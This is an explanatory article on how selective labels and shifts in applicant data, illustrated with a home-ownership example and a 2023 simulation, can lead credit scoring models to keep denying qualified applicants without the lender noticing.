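# How Changes in Applicant Data Can Lead to Lasting Credit Denial

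## How a credit model decides, and why it may never see its mistakes

A credit model is a statistical formula that estimates how likely an applicant is to repay a loan. Its inputs, called features, are recorded facts about the applicant, such as income, past debts or home ownership. Lenders fit the formula to the records of earlier borrowers, whose loans have ended in repayment or default, and then apply it to new applicants. These formulas are also known as scorecards. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) puts outstanding US consumer credit in 2023 at more than $5 trillion and notes that scorecards played an important part in approving it.

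The method works to the extent that later applicants resemble earlier ones. Applicant data can change when fewer applicants own homes because homes have become less affordable, when a lender drops a question from its form, or when a new law makes a fact expensive to check. The resulting errors would be minor and temporary if the lender found out about them, but often it can't, because the people it wrongly turns away never get a loan to repay.

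### The lending cycle

*Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) describes lending as a cycle that repeats every period. The lender fits a model to all the outcomes it has collected. It scores each new applicant and any rejected applicant who has reapplied, and approves those whose predicted probability of repayment is above a threshold. It later records which new borrowers repaid, adds these outcomes to the training data and fits the model again.

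The threshold comes from money. Take a lender with 100 applicants and one feature, home ownership. Sixty applicants own their homes and repay with probability 0.96. Forty rent and repay with probability 0.84. A repaid loan earns the lender $300 and a default loses it $1,700, so a loan to someone who repays with probability p has an expected profit of

300p − 1,700(1 − p) = 2,000p − 1,700 dollars.

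The expected profit is zero at p = 1,700/2,000 = 0.85. A loan to an owner earns $220 on average and a loan to a renter loses $20, so the lender approves the owners and denies the renters. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) gives the same rule in general form. A repaid loan earns 1 − c, a default loses c, and the lender approves whenever the probability of repayment is at least c. Dividing the $300 gain and the $1,700 loss by $2,000 gives 0.15 and 0.85, so c = 0.85. If the lender knew the true probabilities, no other policy would earn it more.

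On average, 33.6 of the 40 renters would have repaid. The lender rejects them all to avoid the six or seven who would not, which saves it $800. An applicant is *qualified* here if their true probability of repaying, given the facts being considered, is above the threshold of 0.85. Based on home ownership alone, every renter falls one percentage point short. If the lender also knew another fact, such as income, it might find that some renters are well above 0.85 and others well below.

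Finally, suppose the lender starts with the records of 100 people, in the same proportions, who borrowed from it before it had a model. It has outcomes for both groups, and its two estimates, 0.96 and 0.84, are correct. Once it starts using the model to decide who gets a loan, however, every new record describes an owner.

### Repayment is visible only for the approved

Statisticians call the recorded outcome of a case its label. When a decision determines which cases have labels, they call this the *selective labels* problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces the term to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, whose main example was bail. A judge can learn whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the defendant is released. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the difficulty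 as one of testing, because the data available for evaluating a new system come from the old one that people hope to improve.

Some missing labels exist but are hidden from the decision-maker. For example, a hospital may lack the outcome of a patient who was later treated elsewhere, and *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) points out that linking records can recover it. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) distinguishes hidden labels from labels that come into being only with approval. Repayment is the second kind, so a rejected applicant has no repayment record on that loan to look up.

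The gaps in repayment data can be large. In LendingClub's data for 2012, Mansouri counted 390,644 applications and 53,367 issued loans with known outcomes. Of the applications, 180,903, or 46%, had a recorded credit score below 660, the platform's minimum, and none of them led to a loan. A fixed rule caused this gap, not a model that had gone wrong, but the effect on the evidence is the same, because nobody can learn from those records how applicants below 660 would have repaid.

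Kozodoi and colleagues had a rare sample of loans that a lender had approved at random. The lender was Monedo, which made small loans in Spain. Among 39,579 applicants it accepted in the ordinary way, 39% were bad risks, meaning that they fell at least three months behind. Among 1,967 applicants approved at random, 66% were. So the accepted group made applicants as a whole look much safer than they were. The same figures also suggest that the lender was right about most of those it rejected, which selective labels would normally hide along with its mistakes. Kozodoi and colleagues give its historical acceptance rate as 20% to 40%. If the random sample mirrors the applicants of those years, between 73% and 84% of those rejected would have been bad risks.

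A lender that tests its model only on people it approved is therefore testing it on the wrong population. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, report that the industry calls building and judging a model this way the "known good-bad" approach, and warn that it can be highly misleading. In the home-ownership example, 4% of the lender's new loans default, but 8.8% would if it approved every applicant. Testing only on approved borrowers can also lead a lender to choose a worse model. Mansouri compared three models of LendingClub defaults by their average loss on the worst-predicted 5% of cases. Two of the three pairwise rankings reversed when the comparison used an estimate for all applicants instead of accepted borrowers only, though that estimate had to extrapolate into the region below 660 where there were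 no loans.

### Wrong approvals come to light, wrong denials may not

Suppose the owners' true probability of repaying drops from 0.96 to 0.80. The lender mistakenly keeps approving them and loses an average of $100 per loan, but it records the defaults. If it pools each round of 60 loans with all its earlier data, its estimate for owners falls to 0.88 after one round, 0.853 after two and 0.84 after three. It then stops lending to them, having lost about $18,000. If it had refitted its model on the latest round alone, it would have stopped after the first round.

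If the owners instead stay as they were and the renters' probability rises from 0.84 to 0.90, every renter becomes qualified, and each round of denials costs the lender $4,000 in forgone profit. The lender's estimate for renters stays at 0.84 no matter how many rounds pass, because no renter has borrowed. Discarding old records would not help in this case, because the lender would then have no data on renters and would be left with whatever guess its formula happened to make about them.

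Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem*, describe this asymmetry, in which false acceptances get corrected over time but a false rejection can perpetuate itself. *Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret* (2023) adds that the damage accumulates, since each retraining uses a set of borrowers that earlier rejections have already skewed. Even when a lender is right to stop lending to owners, it stops collecting evidence about them, so it will not notice if they recover.

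This can happen even if the population never changes. If renters had always repaid with probability 0.90, the expected number of defaults among the lender's first 40 renters would be four. But there is about a one in ten chance of seven or more, and seven are enough to push the estimate below 0.85. The lender would then shut out a qualified group because of bad luck in its first batch. The estimate for owners would recover from similar bad luck as more owners borrowed.

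Kilbertus and colleagues prove a general version. They consider a group of applicants who are truly above the threshold but whom the lender's current rule rejects. Among the rules that look best on data gathered under the current rule, at least one still rejects the group and earns less than the best possible rule. This happens because the group does not appear in the lender's records, so rules that differ only in whether they approve the group perform identically on those records. The lender could therefore choose the worse rule, although the proof does not show that it must.

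*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a starker example, in which the applicant population never changes. Applicants come in two types, which the feature x codes as −1 and 1. Ninety per cent are type −1, and everyone of either type repays. The model has one adjustable number, θ, which must lie between zero and some maximum B. It gives each applicant the score θx, and the lender approves scores of zero or more. When the model is fitted to everybody, the best θ is 0, and all applicants get loans. But if the lender starts with any positive θ, it approves only type 1. Those applicants all repay, so refitting on their records pushes θ to its maximum. The lender still rejects the other 90%, now with scores further below zero, although they would all have repaid.

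The example is deliberately extreme. The model has only one number to adjust, so favorable data about type 1 raises that type's score and automatically lowers the score of type −1. A model that keeps a separate estimate for each group, like the home-ownership model, would leave its estimate for renters unchanged if it stopped observing them. Real scorecards are somewhere in between. They have many features that share information across groups, and how they score a group they no longer observe depends on how the formula extrapolates.

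Lenders have long tried to fill the gap with *reject inference*, the practice of assigning probable outcomes to rejected applicants and adding them to the training data. If those outcomes come from a model of accepted borrowers, they reproduce its errors. Kozodoi and colleagues, who propose a careful version of the method, conclude that reject inference has modest potential to improve scorecards. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) examines a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, and 169 of those accepted defaulted. It concludes that the bank's data are not enough to determine the quantity that reject inference is meant to correct. It also reports a finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) that when a model is repeatedly retrained, such methods can raise its accuracy while its recall, the share of the sought-after cases it identifies, collapses. Lenders can instead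 get real outcomes by approving some applicants whom the model would reject or by telling rejected applicants what they could change.

### A denial, a wrong prediction, and a wrong prediction that lasts

Chien and colleagues say that a lending system *censors* a set of features if, from some period onwards, every model it deploys rejects every applicant who has them, so the lender never observes whether such people repay. The definition applies to features rather than people, so if the system censors renters, a renter who buys a home can still get a loan. It also covers the system's whole working life, assuming no outside intervention, so an observer of a lender still in business can say only that the rejections have continued so far.

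Chien and colleagues say explicitly that censoring is not good or bad in itself. In the original example, the lender denies every renter in every round, and its estimate that renters repay with probability 0.84 is exactly right, so censoring occurs without any error. If the lender instead estimated 0.70, the prediction would be badly wrong, but correcting it would not get any renter a loan, because 0.84 is still below the 0.85 threshold. The error keeps qualified applicants from getting loans only when the true probability is above 0.85 and the estimate is below it.

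That error will last unless something brings renters back into the data. A change unrelated to the model's accuracy could do this. For example, if better debt collection cut the loss on a default from $1,700 to $1,500, the break-even point would fall to 1,500/1,800, or about 0.83. The lender would begin approving renters based on its old estimate of 0.84 and would learn their true repayment rate within a round or two. A small change like this can bring back a group just below the line, but a group that the model places at 0.50 will wait much longer, regardless of its true repayment rate.

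Counting denials or showing that a model has become inaccurate therefore provides only weak evidence of lasting error. A study has to show that the error moves applicants across the approval threshold and that no later evidence corrects it.

### Kinds of change in the data

X stands for an applicant's features, and Y for whether the applicant repays. P(X) is the mix of features among applicants, and P(Y | X) is the probability that an applicant with given features repays.

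In *covariate shift*, P(X) changes between the training data and later applicants while P(Y | X) stays the same. Pacchiano and colleagues give the example of a bank that at first gets requests only for loans under $1,000 and later gets requests for larger ones. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, summarise the standard result that covariate shift doesn't require a new model if the old and new data cover the same range of feature values and the old model had the right form. The bank doesn't meet the first condition, because it has no data on how larger loans turn out. A lender that sorts applicants only into owners and renters, and has a correct estimate for each group, meets both conditions even when the proportion of owners to renters changes.

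In *concept shift*, P(Y | X) itself changes, as it did for the renters whose probability of repaying rose from 0.84 to 0.90. The old estimate is now wrong, and the old records alone can't correct it.

In *missingness shift*, the applicants stay the same but the way their data is recorded changes. Zhou and colleagues define it formally: the joint distribution of X and Y is the same in both periods, but the lender sees only a masked copy of X, with some entries replaced by zero, and the pattern of masking differs between the periods. Their motivating example was a hospital system whose records marked 40.5% of 121,329 adults as vaccinated against COVID-19, when between 75.7% and 90.3% of adults in the region had received a dose. Adding a question to the intake form would have changed the data overnight without changing anyone's health.

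Zhou and colleagues show that missingness shift reduces to covariate shift if the lender's file marks missing entries as missing, and the gaps arise at random or depend only on facts that the file always contains. "Unknown" is then one more value of the feature. If the file instead stores a blank as "does not own a home", owners with missing records are counted as non-owners. When the share of missing records changes, the repayment rate of recorded non-owners changes too, even though no individual has become more or less likely to repay. To the lender, this looks just like concept shift.

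The lender's own selection also creates a shift between the borrowers it learns from and the applicants it scores. Coston and colleagues treat this as covariate shift, which is valid when the lender decided using only recorded features. Kozodoi and colleagues list ways this condition can fail. A loan officer may overrule the score because of something that is not in the file, or an earlier scorecard may have used a feature that is no longer available because of privacy rules or a change of data supplier. Past approvals then depended on information the new model lacks, and accepted borrowers may differ from rejected applicants with the same recorded features.

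Chien and colleagues describe three ways a change in a feature could lead to lasting credit denial for qualified applicants, using home ownership as the example. The feature's distribution may change across all applicants, for example if homes become less affordable. It may change only in a subgroup, for example if disclosure becomes optional and some owners choose not to mention their homes. Or the feature may become hard to measure, for example if a law makes verification so slow and expensive that lenders avoid it.

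The examples are hypothetical, and the three routes do not correspond one to one with the three statistical kinds of shift. Chien and colleagues' category of changes across all applicants includes both a real fall in home ownership and a case where the lender stops asking about home ownership but its model still uses the answer. The first is covariate shift if repayment rates stay steady. The second is missingness shift, which can make the prediction wrong for a homeowner who has done nothing wrong, as soon as the field goes blank.

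## The 2023 simulation of a shifted feature

Chien and colleagues argue that *feature shift*, a change in how often applicants have each value of a feature, can lead a lending system to censor people who would repay. Feature shift occurs in all three of their home-ownership examples, in which homes become less affordable, disclosure becomes optional or verification becomes too costly. They also name three causes of censoring other than shifts in the data: an unrepresentative first sample, data that are noisier for some groups than for others, and changes to the lender's approval criteria.

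Their evidence on feature shift is a single simulation with invented applicants, in which an abstract number called x₁ takes the place of home ownership.

### The set-up

Each simulated applicant has two numerical features, x₁ and x₂, and a marker, z, which equals 1 for the 15% of applicants who belong to a fixed subgroup. The chance of repayment rises with the sum x₁ + x₂ + z − 0.5, so subgroup members are more likely to repay than other applicants with the same features. In the paper's main experiments, a system that started from representative data approved 58.6% of the subgroup's applications and 33.8% of all applications.

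The lender's model is a logistic regression. It multiplies each feature by a fitted number, called a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of repayment. The fitting procedure penalizes large coefficients, which keeps a few odd records from making the coefficients extreme. Each period, the lender refits the model to all the outcomes it has collected.

Chien and colleagues compare two versions of the simulation. In the first, x₁ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for everyone. In the second, the subgroup's records in the initial training data have a mean x₁ of −5, with the same standard deviation. Fewer than one in a hundred of these shifted records have an x₁ closer to 0 than to −5, so the shifted and unshifted values barely overlap.

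In their main experiments, Chien and colleagues ran each system for 12 periods with 100 new applicants per period, and the lender approved anyone whose predicted probability of repayment was above 0.5. They don't restate these settings for the feature-shift simulation or give the size of its first training sample. The 0.5 threshold is much more lenient than the 0.85 in the home-ownership example, and it suits a lender that loses as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan.

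### The result

The model that started from shifted records rejected every subgroup applicant in every period. To see whether a lender would notice, Chien and colleagues looked at the area under the curve (AUC), a common measure of how well a model ranks people. *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates* explains that, in lending, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen borrower who repaid has a higher score than a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random scores.

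The researchers calculated the AUC in two ways. The *observed AUC* comes from the training data the lender has collected over time. The *true AUC* comes from an unbiased sample of all applicants, which the researchers could draw because they had generated everyone's outcome.

| | Observed AUC | True AUC |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.756 | 0.756 |
| Shift in the subgroup's first records | 0.787 | 0.614 |

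The true AUC fell by 0.142, a large drop, while the observed AUC rose by 0.031. The rise deserves less weight because the observed AUC varies by more than that between systems that should be alike. Chien and colleagues also simulated an unrepresentative first sample and a change in approval criteria, and compared each simulation with a system without the problem. That comparison system has a true AUC of 0.756 in all three simulations, but its observed AUC is 0.795, 0.774 and 0.756, a range of 0.039.

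The finding that the lender's measure did not fall does hold up. In the other two simulations, the observed AUC rose by 0.016 while the true AUC fell by about 0.1. In the main experiments, which used eight different processes to generate applicants, the observed AUC was higher than the true AUC every time the lender took no corrective step.

### Why the lender's own measure misses the damage

The AUC is the proportion of pairs, each with one person who repays and one who defaults, in which the model ranks the repayer as the better risk. When the population has two groups, there are four kinds of pair. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on medical testing, writes the overall AUC as a weighted average of the AUCs for each kind. Two of these compare people within a group, and the other two compare people across groups. Kallus and Zhou introduced the cross-group measure in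 *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (2019) to show when a model ranks one group's good risks below another group's bad ones.

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants, 150 belong to the subgroup. Ninety of those 150 would repay, as would 340 of the other 850. When a sound model compares an applicant who would repay with one who would not, it ranks them correctly 76% of the time, whether they come from the same group or different groups. A faulty model ranks applicants just as well within each group but scores everyone in the subgroup below everyone else.

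| Who repays | Who defaults | Number of pairs | Sound model ranks correctly | Faulty model ranks correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other applicant | Other applicant | 173,400 | 76% | 76% |
| Subgroup member | Subgroup member | 5,400 | 76% | 76% |
| Other applicant | Subgroup member | 20,400 | 76% | 100% |
| Subgroup member | Other applicant | 45,900 | 76% | 0% |
| All pairs | | 245,100 | 76% | 64% |

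The faulty model ranks people within each group as well as before, but its overall AUC is 0.64, close to the simulation's 0.614. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) makes the general point that inconsistent ranking between groups can lower the overall AUC even when a model does well within each group.

All the extra errors come from pairs in which a subgroup member repays and someone else defaults. Once the faulty model is in use, no subgroup member gets a loan, so the lender never learns which of them would have repaid. It therefore can't form these pairs from its new records. Most of the pairs it can form compare two people outside the subgroup, whom the model still ranks well.

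The subgroup's early records could even raise the observed AUC. They stay in the training data, and if nearly all of those early borrowers defaulted, the model is right to rank them last. Suppose the lender has outcomes for 400 people outside the subgroup, of whom 240 repaid and 160 defaulted, and the AUC among them is 0.75. Adding 15 subgroup members who defaulted and have the lowest scores creates 3,600 new pairs, all ranked correctly. The AUC rises to 0.77 because the lender's test includes only subgroup members whom the model was right to score low.

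This second effect depends on how one defines the observed AUC. Chien and colleagues first define it over all the training data, but in describing their main results they say it covers only applicants the model approved. That would exclude the subgroup's early records, and an AUC for approved applicants alone can also be misleadingly low. In the home-ownership example, the lender approves only owners and gives them all the same score, so its observed AUC is 0.5, no better than chance. Across all 100 applicants, the AUC is 0.68. The model's estimates are exactly right, so a gap between observed and true AUC doesn't by itself show that a model's estimates are wrong.

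Real lenders have the same measurement problem. Kozodoi and colleagues used Monedo's randomly approved loans to check how well a lender could estimate a scorecard's AUC from accepted applicants only. The estimates were typically off by about 0.12. Estimates from a method that also used rejected applicants, with assumed probabilities in place of their unknown outcomes, were off by about 0.01. Most lenders have no such random sample, but *Redesigning ratings*, by Kraft, Kroisandt and Müller, shows how a bank that stores data only on accepted applicants can still calculate upper and lower bounds for the AUC.

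Chien and colleagues also tried several measures of how reliable a model's probabilities are, and found little difference between the lender's data and an unbiased sample. A simple table of approval rates would reveal the denials, because the lender knows the features of everyone who applies and the subgroup's rate would be zero. But the lender would need to know which group to look up, such as applicants under 35 who have no credit card, an example Chien and colleagues give. With 20 yes-or-no features, pairs of answers define 760 groups. Even after finding a group with no approvals, the lender would not know whether its members would have repaid.

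### How the shift could produce a wrong coefficient

Chien and colleagues do not report the fitted coefficients for this simulation, so the reason for the denials has to be inferred from the set-up. Most likely, the early records contain almost no information about how subgroup members with an ordinary x₁ repay, so the model assigns a large negative coefficient to z.

Suppose the sum x₁ + x₂ + z − 0.5 is the log-odds of repayment, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability of repaying and the probability of defaulting. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% probability of repayment. Also suppose that z is 0 outside the subgroup and that the model has estimated everything correctly except the coefficient on z, whose true value is 1. The table shows what two possible coefficients on z imply for a subgroup member with x₂ = 0.

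| Coefficient on z | Probability of repaying when x₁ = −5 | Probability of repaying when x₁ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1.1% | 62% |
| −3 (wrong) | 0.02% | 3% |

The early records have an x₁ of around −5, where both versions predict that nearly everyone defaults. If the first sample had 100 people, about 15 of them from the subgroup, it would not be surprising if none of the 15 had repaid, and the lender would have almost no basis for choosing between the two versions. Later applicants have an x₁ of around 0, where the correct coefficient puts a typical subgroup member well above the 0.5 threshold and the wrong one puts them far below it.

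If none of the early subgroup borrowers repaid, lowering the coefficient always improves the fit a little, and only the penalty on large coefficients keeps the coefficient from falling further. A strong penalty would keep it near zero, and subgroup members with good values of x₁ and x₂ would still get loans. Over 12 periods of 100 new applicants each, about 180 subgroup members would apply. Assuming x₂ varies as much as x₁, the coefficient would have to be around −3 or lower to reject all of them. If this explanation is right, complete denial requires a weak penalty as well as a small first sample, or some other detail that Chien and colleagues do not report.

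A related simulation in the same paper gives the explanation some support. Chien and colleagues removed from the first sample every subgroup member who had repaid. The fitted coefficient on z started out negative and stayed negative as long as no subgroup member could get a loan. When rejected applicants could change x₁ enough to win approval, their repayments entered the data and the coefficient rose. A very low x₁ could have much the same effect as removing the people who repaid, since it would leave few or none of them in the sample.

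Models fitted to real data can also have coefficients with the wrong sign. Kozodoi and colleagues fitted one logistic regression to Monedo's accepted applicants and another to its randomly approved ones. Among the five most important features, some coefficients differed in size and at least one had the opposite sign. The lender's past selection of borrowers caused this, not a shifted feature, though some of the difference may be due to chance because there were fewer than 2,000 random approvals.

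The explanation also assumes that the early subgroup borrowers really had a low x₁ and defaulted because of it, which Chien and colleagues do not say. If x₁ was merely misrecorded, most of those borrowers would have repaid despite a recorded value of −5. The model would then need a coefficient of about 6 on z to fit their records, and it would approve almost all later subgroup members. A real difference in x₁ therefore fits the reported denials better than a recording error does.

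If the difference was real, this is covariate shift, because people with given features are as likely to repay as before. The model has the right form but lacks data in the range where later subgroup applicants fall. A much larger first sample would largely solve the problem. Among 100,000 early borrowers, 15,000 would belong to the subgroup, and well over 100 of them would have repaid, enough to estimate the coefficient on z fairly accurately. Kozodoi and colleagues note that logistic regression needs no correction for selective approval if past decisions depended only on features the model includes. A large lender would be at greater risk if its formula had the wrong shape, for example if x₁ actually mattered less at very low values, because extra records around −5 would not help it extrapolate to 0.

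Refitting the model every period does not help a lender that started with few records. All the new outcomes come from outside the subgroup, so they improve the estimates for x₁ and x₂, but the original subgroup records remain the only evidence about z. Discarding old data could end the censoring, because with no subgroup records left, the penalty would pull the coefficient on z to zero and some subgroup members would be approved. Discarding old data had the opposite effect in the example from Valdrighi and colleagues, because their model had no separate coefficient for the group it rejected.

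### From x₁ to home ownership

A yes-or-no feature such as home ownership can hardly shift as far as x₁ did. If 60% of applicants own their homes, the standard deviation is 0.49, so even a fall to zero would lower the mean by only 1.2 standard deviations. A fall of five standard deviations would require more than 96% of applicants to own homes at the start and none at the end. Chien and colleagues did not test smaller shifts, so their simulation doesn't show how large a shift must be to cause censoring.

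The simulation also covers only one of their three routes, a change within a subgroup. They did not simulate a feature shifting for all applicants, or a lender avoiding a fact because checking it costs too much. The explanation above depends on the fact that the model included the subgroup's marker, z, as a feature. Without z or a closely related feature, the model would have no coefficient that could penalize the subgroup as such.

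The simulation also reverses the timing of the three home-ownership examples, in which the training records are ordinary and the later applicants differ from them. In the simulation, the unusual values are in the first training records and the later applicants are ordinary. This resembles a lender whose first borrowers from some group applied during an exceptionally bad year.

When the change comes later, a model can deny people even if all its coefficients are correct. For example, with every coefficient correct, the simulated model predicts a 1.1% chance of repayment for a subgroup member whose x₁ is recorded as −5 and whose x₂ is 0, and it rejects the applicant. The prediction is right if x₁ really is −5, but if the true value is still 0 and only the record has changed, the applicant has a 62% chance of repaying and the denial is a mistake.

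## Fewer applicants who own homes

In the simplest of Chien and colleagues' home-ownership examples, homes actually become less affordable, so more applicants rent. Whether this makes a lender's model wrong depends on how well renters who would once have bought homes repay their loans.

### How far ownership has fallen

US home ownership peaked at 69.2% in 2004, according to the National Association of Home Builders' *Homeownership Rate Edges Down to 65%* (2026). The US Census Bureau's *Housing Vacancies and Homeownership* (2026) gives a rate of 65.5% for the third quarter of 2026, which is 3.7 percentage points lower. The Census Bureau could not statistically distinguish that rate from the 65.0% of the previous quarter or the 65.3% of a year earlier.

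Changes in homeownership vary by age. Among householders under 35, ownership fell from 36.4% to 35.2% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, the largest drop of any age group, while it rose slightly among those aged 45 to 54. Walsh, Choi and Goodman (2026), in *The Homeownership Gap Between Young Adults and Older Adults Is Widening*, report that the gap between these groups is widening especially in high-cost cities. A lender whose customers are mostly young or mostly live in expensive cities could see a larger change than the national average.

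The usual homeownership rate is the share of occupied homes whose owner lives there. Hembre, Horowitz and Xu (2026), in *New homeownership measure puts people first*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, counted adults instead and found that 53% own their home. They illustrate the difference with a street of five homes and 14 adults. Owners live in four of the homes, so the usual rate is 80%, but only seven of the adults are owners. The rest include one couple's grown-up son and a friend who shares an owner's house. If the son moved out and rented a sixth home on the street, the usual rate would drop to 67%, although the same seven people would still own homes.

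Loan applicants are individual adults, so 53% is closer to what a lender would record if everyone applied. The usual rate can also change when households split up or combine, which makes it a poor guide to how a lender's own data are changing.

### Fifteen new renters

The lender in the running example has 100 applicants. Sixty own their homes and repay with probability 0.96, 40 rent and repay with probability 0.84, and the lender approves anyone above 0.85. Suppose only 45 of its next 100 applicants are owners. This drop is about four times the national fall in homeownership since 2004 and happens in one step, so it exaggerates the real change.

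If the 15 new renters repay at the same rate as other renters, every score stays accurate. The lender approves 45 people instead of 60, and its expected profit falls from $13,200 to $9,900. It denies 15 more people, but lending to them would have lost an average of $20 per loan. The mix of applicants has changed but the repayment rates of owners and renters have not, so this is pure covariate shift.

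Now suppose that the 15 would still repay with probability 0.96. They have the jobs and savings of people who used to buy homes, but they can no longer afford to buy. If all 55 renters got loans, 33.6 + 14.4 = 48 would repay on average, a rate of 48/55 = 0.873. That is above the threshold, and approving every renter would earn the lender $2,500. But the lender keeps denying them all, because its estimate for renters is still 0.84 and no renter gets a loan that could change it. For this lender, the rise in renters' repayment rate as a group is concept shift, even though no individual has become more likely to repay.

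The truth may well lie in between. Rising prices are likely to shut out the buyers with the least money first, and those buyers may be riskier than other owners. For example, the 15 might repay with probability 0.90 and the other 45 owners with probability 0.98, which average to the original 0.96. When the 15 rent instead, the average repayment probability rises among both owners and renters, although no individual's probability has changed.

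| Repayment by the 15 new renters | Repayment by the 45 owners | Repayment by all 55 renters | Profit the lender forgoes by denying renters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.840 | None |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.856 | $700 |
| 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.873 | $2,500 |

In the middle case, the lender can see in its records that defaults among owners fall from 4% to 2%. This could be a sign that weaker owners have joined the renters, but a better economy would produce the same drop.

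Denying all renters is a mistake if the 15 repay with a probability above about 0.877. If they would have repaid with a probability of 0.96 as owners, the denial is a mistake unless renting lowers that probability by more than about eight percentage points, out of the 12 that separate owners from renters.

This result depends heavily on the renters' original repayment rate. It was only one percentage point below the threshold, so adding a few people who were likely to repay was enough to lift the group's average above it. If the original 40 had repaid at a rate of 0.75, adding 15 people at 0.96 would have raised the average to only 0.81, and a lender that knew only whether applicants owned homes would have been right to keep denying renters. The size of the shift mainly affects how much money the lender forgoes. If four in 100 applicants were new renters, which is about the size of the national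 change, the average would rise to 0.851 and the lender would forgo only $80.

### Does owning a home make people repay?

Home ownership helps to predict repayment. *Important Factors Determining Fintech Loan Default* (Croux, Jagtiani and colleagues, 2020) found that it was an important factor in default on loans that LendingClub made between 2007 and 2018. In *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026), home ownership was among the three features that most influenced the 2018 predictions of a model fitted to LendingClub loans.

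These are associations, and they would look the same whether owning a home caused people to repay or only marked those who would repay anyway. Ownership could help people repay because they can borrow against the home in an emergency. But buying a home takes savings, a steady income and a mortgage lender's approval, so owners may already be people who would repay. The 15 new renters would repay at a rate of 0.84 if ownership is purely a cause and 0.96 if it is purely a marker.

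Suppose owning a home is a marker of income, and only income affects repayment. People with high incomes repay with probability 0.98 and people with low incomes with probability 0.78. Of the 60 owners, 54 have high incomes, as do 12 of the 40 renters. Owners then repay with probability 0.96 and renters with probability 0.84, as in the original example, even though owning a home does not affect whether anyone repays.

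A lender that records income approves the 66 people with high incomes, whether they own or rent. When a typical group of 15 owners become renters, the lender's decisions about them don't change and its estimates stay accurate. A lender that records only home ownership now underestimates how likely renters are to repay, and denies them when it should approve them. This change is covariate shift for the first lender and concept shift for the second.

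*Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift* (Rezaei, Liu and colleagues, 2020) links covariate shift to there being no unrecorded factor that influences both the features and the outcome. Income is such a factor for the lender that records only home ownership. Most lenders ask about income, but they may not know about an applicant's savings or help from relatives, which could also influence both.

### When a change in the mix does harm by itself

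Even pure covariate shift can make a model wrong if its formula is too simple or if new applicants have feature values that don't appear in the training data.

If a formula is too simple to represent the true relationship between features and outcomes, the fitted model is a compromise that works best where the old data were densest. This result goes back to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira, which Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues summarize in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023). *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) similarly notes that an over-constrained medical model may fit well only in some regions of the data.

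A model with separate estimates for owners and renters avoids this problem. But suppose the application form offers three answers, "own", "rent" and "live with parents", and the formula gives all non-owners the same score. Of the original 40 non-owners, 30 rent and repay with probability 0.82, and ten live with their parents and repay with probability 0.90, for an average of 0.84. Then homes become less affordable, and 15 people who would have owned homes live with their parents instead and repay with probability 0.90. The repayment rate for each answer has not changed, so this is covariate shift. Yet the 55 non-owners now repay at an average rate of 0.856, while the lender still scores them at 0.84 and denies them all.

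#### Importance weighting

The standard correction is *importance weighting*. The lender refits the model to its old records, but counts each record

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

times, where p_old(x) and p_new(x) are the shares of old and new applicants with feature value x. An owner's record counts 0.45/0.60 = 0.75 times, a renter's counts 0.30/0.30 = 1 time, and the record of someone living with their parents counts 0.25/0.10 = 2.5 times. The weighted estimate for non-owners is

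(30 × 0.82 + 25 × 0.90) / 55 = 0.856,

which is right for the new mix. The lender needs no new outcomes for this calculation. It needs only the features of its new applicants, which it has even for those it rejects.

But the formula is still too simple. The lender now approves all 55 non-owners and earns $700 on them, gaining $2,500 on those living with their parents and losing $1,800 on the renters. If it gave each answer its own score, it would approve only those living with their parents and keep the full $2,500.

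With a formula of the right form, weighting is unnecessary and can make the estimates less precise. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves, for a large class of such models, that ordinary unweighted fitting is as accurate on the new population as any method can be, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Its prediction error shrinks in proportion to

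Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n,

where n is the number of old records. The matrices I_S and I_T measure how much information a typical old record and a typical new applicant's record carry about each coefficient in the model. If the two populations are the same, the numerator is simply the number of coefficients. It grows when predictions for the new applicants rely on coefficients that the old data barely determine. The simulated lender that rejected a whole subgroup probably had this problem, because its early records revealed almost nothing about the subgroup's coefficient.

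More flexible models do not remove the problem entirely. Gogolashvili and colleagues studied kernel ridge regression, a method that can fit complicated curves. They showed that whenever it can't represent the true relationship, training it without weights still leads to the best fit for the old population. For neural networks, they cite experiments by Byrd and Lipton (2019) in which weighting had an effect early in training that then faded.

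Weighting also makes the estimate less precise. In the example, ten people stand in for 25, so one extra default among them lowers the weighted estimate for non-owners by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points without weights. Rezaei and colleagues say importance weighting is often brittle for this reason, even when the shift seems mild. Gogolashvili and colleagues show that capping the largest weights can help if the lender chooses the cap well.

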